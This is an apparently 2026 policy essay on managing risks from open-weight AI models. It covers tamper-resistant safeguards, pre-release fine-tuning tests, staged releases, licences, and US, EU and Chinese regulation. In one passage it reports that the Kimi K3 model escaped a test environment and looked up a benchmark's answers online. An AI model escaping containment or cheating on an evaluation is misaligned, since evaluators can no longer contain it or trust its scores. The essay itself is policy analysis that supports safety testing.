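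On Moonshot AI's internal test, by contrast, the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 85.7%, higher than K3.1 Pro. If that result is right, attackers who wanted this skill already had a better free model. Outsiders have not checked the company's figures.

### Training a model to resist alteration

Another approach is to train a finished model so that later changes to its weights do not restore what the developer removed. Researchers do this by simulating such changes during training and rewarding the model for withstanding them. If this worked reliably, a developer could keep refusals in a model that anyone can download.

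*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a method for making safeguards resist tampering, both for restricting knowledge about weapons and for preserving refusals. The paper claimed that this was the first method to withstand the rigorous attacks it tested, and presented this as proof that progress was possible.

Later tests were much less encouraging. O'Brien and colleagues cite work by Che and colleagues and by Qi and colleagues, who found that the method resisted further training poorly. It also made the model write less fluently and lose abilities unrelated to the restricted subject. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparison for these reasons, and because it was expensive and delicate to apply.

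Both findings can be accurate, because a method may withstand every attack its inventors think of and fail against the next one. *TamperBench* (2026) reports that dozens of proposed defences are hard to compare because researchers have tested them against different attacks, with different assumptions about the attacker and different measures of success. It tests 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, against the same nine attacks. A common test makes claims comparable, though a defence that passes may still fail against an attack invented after the weights are public.

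Tamper resistance can raise the effort an attacker needs, but developers can't yet rely on it when deciding whether a dangerous model is safe to publish. They have better reason to rely on filtering training data, at least in biology, because an attacker then has to supply missing knowledge rather than just uncover what is already in the weights.

### Testing the worst case before publication

Since neither method is dependable, a developer needs to know what its model could do without any safeguards. OpenAI tested this for gpt-oss by fine-tuning the model as an attacker might.

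These tests have to include a safety margin, because attackers will still have the weights in two years, with better software and more training data than the developer had for testing. A model that barely passes on the day of publication may not pass for long. The developer of a proprietary model can repeat the tests every few months and tighten the controls, but the developer of an open model can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

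TechTarget's *China startup Moonshot AI rivals U.S. with cheap open model* reports that OpenAI also announced an indefinite delay to its open model on 12 July 2025, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it needed more safety tests. OpenAI published the weights, as gpt-oss, the following month. It could delay the release without breaking a promise to customers who were already using the model and waiting to download it.

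### Service first, weights later

Several developers now offer a new model through their own service for a while before publishing the weights. During this stage they keep all four safeguards, and they can cancel the release of the weights if they find a serious problem.

| Model | First public step in 2026 | Weights published | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Service on 16 July | 27 July | 11 |
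| GLM-5.3 | Announcement on 14 August | Two-week delay planned | 14 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Preview on 6 October | 29 October | 23 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Service on 23 October | 4 November | 12 |

Moonshot AI met its deadline for K3, as Willison (2026) recorded that day in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models* gave 27 October as Mistral's release date, which would make Mistral two days late, since news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, an Austrian news report, says it published the weights on the 29th. But the Austrian report also says that Mistral had promised them by the end of the month, and a two-day delay could have many ordinary causes.

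The British and American institutes, AISI and CAISI, found in eleven days of testing that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks, but they did not have time for a thorough assessment. NIST, the American standards agency that CAISI belongs to, says K3's overall cyber rating is less certain than those of other models because it came from a single benchmark with 41 tasks. The other ratings drew on more tasks and more kinds of hacking. According to Clark, AISI planned to give K3 the same tests as earlier open models only once its weights were public, when the results could no longer affect the decision to release them.

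Constantin reports that in August, K3 also escaped from a test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online. The model was already available for anyone to download.

Mistral's longer preview had a different weakness. The model was still undergoing reinforcement learning when the preview began, and Mistral trained it for three more weeks before publishing the weights. Mistral says the extra training improved programming, defensive security and reasoning. People who tested the preview on its first day therefore tested a less capable model than the one others later downloaded. A safety test is much more informative if the developer freezes the model first.

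Time also matters for noticing misuse. Suppose a serious kind of abuse turns up on a service once every 60 days on average, at random. The chance of seeing it at least once in *t* days is:

**chance = 1 − e^(−t/60)**

That gives 17% for an 11-day stage and 32% for 23 days. For a 90% chance, the developer would have to wait about 138 days. The 60-day figure is invented, but any abuse that is rare or takes weeks to prepare will usually go undetected in a stage this short. Criminals who know the publication date also have a reason to wait for it, since nobody will be watching them afterwards.

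Another disadvantage of a public service is that its users can't alter the weights. The developer learns how people try to get around the service's filters, which won't exist after publication, but very little about what they could do by retraining the model. Mistral partly addressed this by giving security experts and government authorities a less restricted version before the release. A developer could go further by letting trusted testers retrain the model on the developer's machines, without giving them a copy.

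The staged releases did affect some decisions. According to news.at, Mistral acknowledged that Large 4 could make real attacks easier and said it had adjusted its safeguards accordingly. It also reserved a specialised security variant for selected partners, such as the French company Orange Cyberdefense. Zhipu AI delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's hacking ability. Moonshot AI published K3 on schedule after the institutes' warning, but removed security material from the training of K3's successor. The company attributes the removal to what it saw in training, and K3's record may also have contributed.

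In all four cases, the developer later published the weights. The developers may have judged the results acceptable, but most had announced a release date before outsiders could report anything, and a company that has promised customers a download loses face if it cancels. A preview is a stronger safeguard when the developer says beforehand which test result would stop publication and sets the release date only after the tests.

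### Smaller models, older models and licences

A developer can avoid much of this difficulty by offering its strongest model only through a hosted service and publishing a weaker one, as OpenAI and Google do. This works best if existing open models can already do everything the published model can. Small size alone doesn't guarantee that a model is safe to publish, because distillation can make a small model quite capable and people can run it without a host.

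Developers could also delay publishing their strongest model, which would give defenders lead time unless a competitor published an equally good model first. Waiting hurts a company like Moonshot AI more than it hurts OpenAI. K3.1 Pro attracts users partly because it is close to the frontier, and it would have been much less impressive in April 2027.

Licences are a weak tool against criminals, and developers currently use them for other purposes. Moonshot AI's July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 added one condition to a standard permissive licence. As quoted by Willison, it required products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. Metro Libre reports that K3.1 Pro's licence keeps a similar condition and also requires a separate agreement for large hosting businesses. It lists no other conditions.

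Mistral has become stricter too. It announced its previous large model under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, in *Mistral 3*, and used the same licence for a smaller model in *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (2026). But Large 4 has Mistral's own licence, and anyone who wants to offer the model as a service needs a commercial agreement. These terms protect the developers' income from companies that would otherwise sell the same model more cheaply.

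Agreements with hosting companies could also improve safety, because a developer can identify and sue a company that breaks one. Moonshot AI and Mistral already require some hosts to sign an agreement. Those agreements could require hosts to run filters, provide a way to report abuse and remove users who misuse the model. This wouldn't affect anyone who runs the model on their own hardware, but it would restore some of the safeguards lost through open release for everyone who uses the model through a host.

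### What developers report about safety

Much of this work is at an early stage. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, set out 16 unsolved problems in training data, training methods, evaluation, deployment and monitoring after release. They found limited research on safety tools designed for open-weight models, and they argue that developers need to be open about their methods and test results as well as their weights. Four of the paper's fifteen authors work at AISI.

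Open developers differ most from proprietary developers in how they monitor models after release. They have to look for altered copies on public websites, ask hosts what they see, and learn from incidents that other people report.

The leading open developers have published different kinds of safety results in 2026:

| Developer | Results it published | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Exploit scores for K3.1 Pro with and without the data cuts | Hacking ability of the released model, and the effect of filtering |
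| Mistral | Refusal rates and cyber scores for Large 4 | Behaviour and ability of the released model |
| Zhipu AI | Scores for GLM-5.3 at finding and exploiting flaws | Hacking ability of the released model |

AISI and CAISI provided independent test results for DeepSeek V4 Pro after its weights were public. Defenders and developers of later models can use these results, but testing at that stage can't prevent the model's release.

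Moonshot AI's comparison is the most useful of the developers' own results because it shows how little the safeguard achieved. None of the results in the table measures what an attacker could achieve by retraining the weights, which OpenAI tried to measure for gpt-oss a year earlier. Such a test costs far less than training the model, and Moonshot AI, Mistral and Zhipu AI all have the staff and computers to run it.

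## What governments can and cannot do about open weights

A government can enforce a law on publishing weights only against developers within its reach, but weights published in one country soon become available everywhere. According to Lawfare, the US order of 12 June 2026 against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model and not just to chips. The next day, Zhipu AI released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence and advertised that any business anywhere could download it. Lawfare calls this the market's reply, though Zhipu AI is very unlikely to have prepared the release overnight. The US order had no effect on GLM-5.2, although that model was much weaker at hacking than Anthropic's best models.

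A law that doesn't cover every developer can still reduce the risk. Suppose five companies could publish a model with some dangerous ability, and each independently has a 20% chance of doing so within a year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. A law that stops three of them lowers that chance to 36%. But if the two companies outside the law each have a 60% chance, the same law only lowers the chance from 92% to 84%. American law is closer to the second case, because most of the best open models come from China.

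### Arguments for openness and for limits

The best-known recent defence of open weights is Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, published on 24 July 2026. It appeared eight days after Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, when some American officials were reportedly considering banning US companies from using Chinese open models. The letter argues that open models create competition among cloud companies, chipmakers and application developers as well as among model developers. Companies that host the same model do compete on price, which supports this argument.

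Openness helps protect privacy. The law firm Mishcon de Reya lists sensitive data analysis, regulated work and authorised security testing among the legitimate professional uses of open models. Researchers also need weights for experiments that a hosted service doesn't allow, such as testing whether a safeguard survives retraining.

The letter also warns that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Anthropic's customers experienced such a failure when the June order took two models offline. *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that open models make it harder for a government to interfere with access to information. Cato considers the effect of restrictions on innovation and liberty a greater risk than the models themselves.

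Some advocates want American open models for the sake of national influence. Most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to train a frontier model, so they will build on one that somebody else has published. Just Security argues that they would probably turn to Chinese models if the United States shut down its open-weight development. The venture capital firm a16z, which signed the letter, says that Chinese open models accounted for up to 30% of all AI use in some weeks of 2025. That figure comes from OpenRouter's small and unrepresentative sample, so it is weak evidence about use worldwide. Alibaba's 700 million Qwen downloads on Hugging Face are better evidence of reach, though one user can download a model many times.

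People who want limits on open models usually want them only above some level of danger. In a statement Anthropic published in late July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He considers more capable ones potentially riskier than closed models because it is very hard to apply safeguards to them or monitor their use, and because nobody can withdraw them. An opinion article in Tech Policy Press similarly calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but says they should be subject to the duties to reduce risk that should apply to closed ones.

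The letter admits that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that altered versions are hard to trace. The two sides disagree mainly about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The letter says that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that many teams can find and repair flaws. Amodei thinks wide access is at least as likely to help attackers more, especially in biology, where an attacker might quickly make a dangerous virus but a defence would take years.

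The evidence on software is mixed. Hugging Face used an open model to defend itself, while Epoch AI's researchers used one to attack Firefox using the browser's published fixes. Amodei's argument is stronger in biology, because sharing a model more widely doesn't shorten a vaccine trial.

*Open Models, Closed Minds*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, recounts Dean Ball of OpenAI's argument that open weights are "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in better models. The Center answers on its blog, Truth on the Market, that he can't claim both that the frontier remains valuable and that free models will eliminate the investment needed to reach it. Both could be true, because customers might pay a great deal for the newest model, but for too few months to cover the cost of training it.

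### The companies and their interests

The letter had 25 signatories when Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared it in his first post on X, and Microsoft then posted it with a longer list that included OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). By 2 August, 235 companies and organisations had signed, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Anthropic was the most prominent company that did not sign (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026).

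| Company | Position in 2026 | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opposes a ban; wants stricter chip controls, action against distillation and compulsory tests of all sufficiently capable models | Sells proprietary models; chip controls and action against distillation would hold back competitors |
| OpenAI | Signed the letter after its launch, though its executives have expressed scepticism about open models | Earns its money from proprietary models, but also publishes gpt-oss |
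| Meta | Signed the letter | Earns its money mainly from advertising; has both open and proprietary models |
| Nvidia | Promoted the letter and urges Washington to support American open models | Sells chips to companies that train or run models |

The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* points out that open models widen demand for Nvidia's chips beyond a handful of leading developers. Huang would therefore have reason to sign even if he had no opinion on safety.

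Amodei argues against a ban because it would miss the people he worries about. A rule for American businesses does not affect criminals, and a model that China's army uses in secret is dangerous whether or not anyone publishes it. He acknowledges that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but says that was never his aim. The compulsory tests he proposes would also apply to Anthropic, so this part of his position is the hardest to explain by self-interest alone. However, a large company can afford testing more easily than a small one, which is one reason he would exempt less capable models.

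Signing the letter was a limited concession for OpenAI. The letter asks the government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, and OpenAI can support both while keeping its best models closed. The letter also defends distillation as a common technique but calls for targeted legal action against unlawful copying from closed models, which leaves OpenAI free to pursue its accusation against Moonshot AI.

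### American rules

The US government first chose to monitor open models rather than restrict them. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The NTIA found too little evidence to justify restrictions at the time, or to rule them out in future. It advised the government to collect evidence, judge it against thresholds and be ready to act. CAISI, also part of the Commerce Department, now does some of this work when it tests Chinese models.

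In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced export controls on the weights of some advanced closed models but excluded published weights, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes. A company could therefore need a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer but not to publish them for everyone. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that asks developers to voluntarily submit their most advanced models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. At the end of the month, his administration withdrew the export controls on Anthropic's models but reserved the right to reconsider, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026).

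White House officials briefed the leading American companies on the review on 4 August and said that Chinese open-weight models would not be tested, according to unnamed people cited in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese state news report based on American coverage, says that the framework also excludes American open models. It covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, although the government might review an open model later if its capabilities leap. The framework's text was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders couldn't check these accounts against it.

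The exemption changes little for Chinese models. A voluntary American programme couldn't have made Moonshot AI submit Kimi K3, and CAISI can test any published model by downloading it. The exemption matters more when an American company is about to publish weights, because only a test before publication can prevent a mistake.

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, a bill in Congress, would have the Commerce Department promote American open models and identify what prevents people from using them. The department would also assess models from "foreign adversaries" for risks such as data leaks, censorship and help with biological weapons, and publish a comparison with American models. The sponsor's summary, *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026), describes no provision that would stop anyone from publishing or downloading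 a model.

The bill is a long way from becoming law. Evans introduced it on 27 August as H.R. 10152, and a House subcommittee approved it on 1 September. The bill-tracking site PolicySoup lists it at the committee stage (*H.R. 10152 (119th)*, 2026). It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

Several other American proposals would affect open models:

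| Proposal | What it would do | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure rule | Make US companies say publicly that they use Chinese AI | The administration was discussing it in November |
| Ban on official use | Bar federal agencies and contractors from using Chinese open models | Two Republican committee chairs asked for it in November |
| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 | Make companies keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems | In a House committee in late November |
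| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Set rules on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports | Introduced; its sponsors were revising how it treats state laws in November |

The Trump administration was considering a rule that would make US firms disclose their use of Chinese AI. It would apply to companies like Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Qwen. Officials had not restricted or punished any Chinese AI company at the time, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

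The Kill Switch Act is designed for services and fits open weights poorly. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A developer that gives a model away may never earn that much from it. Even if it did, it could switch off its own service but not anyone else's copy.

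No federal law currently prevents an American company from publishing a dangerous model. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections and take control in January. They are eager to investigate technology companies, but the form of any AI law is still unclear (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Trump resists anything that could slow the industry, and the accord he signed with its leaders in September is voluntary (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

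### European and Chinese rules

The European Union's AI Act binds developers of general-purpose models, including those outside the EU who offer a model there. Since August 2025, developers of new models have had to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Act exempts open-source models from most of the documentation, but not from the copyright policy or the summary. To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a licence that lets people use, modify and share it.

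A model loses its open-source exemption under the EU AI Act if it poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its developer must then test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Protecting a model against theft makes little sense once its weights are public, and the developer has to do most of the risk reduction before release.

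A common estimate of training compute shows where the threshold lies:

**operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens**

Kimi K3.1 Pro has 104 billion active parameters, so it would cross the threshold after training on roughly 16 trillion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion in 2024, so K3.1 Pro is probably close to or above the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1 took less than half the threshold number of operations, yet the model matched OpenAI's first reasoning model. As training becomes more efficient, a fixed threshold misses increasingly capable models, though the European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds.

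Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence doesn't count as open-source if it restricts large users or requires a separate commercial agreement for certain uses. The licences for K3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 4 both require some hosting companies to sign such an agreement, so the models would probably not qualify for the open-source exemption even if they posed no systemic risk.

The European Commission can fine developers and order them to withdraw a model from the EU market. This gives it some influence over a Chinese company that wants European customers, but none over copies that people have already downloaded.

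China currently encourages developers to publish weights. Its 2023 measures on generative AI regulate services offered to the public in mainland China and do not create a licensing requirement for publishing weights abroad. Global Times' *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, an opinion piece in a state newspaper, presents openness as a long-standing Chinese approach and accuses Washington of double standards for promoting its own open models while publicising the risks of foreign ones. Xi Jinping's endorsement of open-source AI in July is better evidence of official policy, though he made it in a speech, which is easier to reverse than a law.

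Most of the leading open models come from a few Chinese companies, so the Chinese government could probably do more than the US government or the EU to prevent the next release. It might only have to tell those companies to keep the weights of new models private. But their existing models would remain available, and developers elsewhere could continue to publish.

### What other measures would change

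Governments that can't prevent publication can still delay it. Chip controls do this by limiting the computing power of developers who might publish. At the growth rate in the earlier example, halving a follower's compute adds about three and a half months to its lag.

Amodei calls chip controls the most direct way to keep China from overtaking the United States. Moonshot AI's shortage of capacity after K3's launch suggests that Chinese companies do lack chips. But smuggling and rented foreign data centres weaken the controls. Lau, Frame and colleagues describe allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, helped supply China with restricted chips. Members of Congress from both parties responded by seeking stricter controls in the annual defence bill. Even perfect controls on sales to China would not delay a model from Mistral or an American developer.

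Action against distillation would also lengthen the lag, perhaps by some months, though nobody has measured the effect. Sanctions could deter companies from collecting data through false accounts, but by November the Treasury had only threatened to impose them. A government would have to distinguish this practice from ordinary distillation, which many American companies rely on.

Export controls on open models themselves look much less promising. Just Security argues that they would be porous and ineffective, and that governments should instead base the rules for releasing a model on its risks. Khawam (2026) also holds that controls work only at the right points in the supply chain, in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

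One way governments could control the use of the largest open models is by regulating the companies that host them. Developers might require filtering and monitoring in their agreements with hosts, and a government could make both a legal duty for every host in the country. The International Center for Law & Economics, which thinks policymakers overrate chip controls, similarly emphasises cloud services, identity systems and monitoring tools.

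Lawfare mentions a proposal to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. This would mostly push customers towards other hosts or other models. A duty to monitor misuse would be better targeted if it covered every sufficiently capable model, whatever its origin. Monitoring would reduce privacy for customers who choose a host because it promises to keep no data. Serious criminals could also avoid it by renting chips to run a model themselves, using a host abroad or running a smaller model on their own hardware.

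No study has measured how much misuse a hosting rule would prevent. The closest evidence is AISI's work on breaking the safeguards of existing systems, which suggests hosts could stop many casual misusers and slow some determined ones.

Governments can fund defence no matter who publishes a model or where. The work can be done before an open model catches up, and it remains useful afterwards. Trump's June order told agencies to set up a clearinghouse where the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure can cooperate on cybersecurity. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, has a section on supporting the maintainers of critical open-source software, many of whom have neither Mozilla's staff nor its budget.

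The evidence is better for funding defences than for any other measure in this section, because Mozilla's repairs to Firefox protect users against attackers with any model, open or closed. Public money would probably achieve most where, as with Firefox, one repair reaches many machines automatically. In biology, governments could pay for screening orders for genetic material and for faster vaccine production, but they would have to start years before a dangerous model appeared.

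Only an agreement between states could put every leading developer under the same limit. Amodei says compulsory testing would have to be global to work, and even the Chinese Communist Party would need to take part. He thinks limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons may be possible because such weapons would threaten China too.

There is little direct evidence that he is right, since no treaty limits the publication of weights. But Chinese developers have shown some caution without one. Zhipu AI delayed GLM-5.3 because of its hacking ability, and Moonshot AI removed security material from the training of K3.1 Pro. An agreement might begin with shared tests and a ban in every country on publishing the weights of models above a set level of biological capability. Such a ban would be easier to verify than a limit on secret training because other countries would notice a violation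 as soon as the weights appeared online, although by then people would already have copies.
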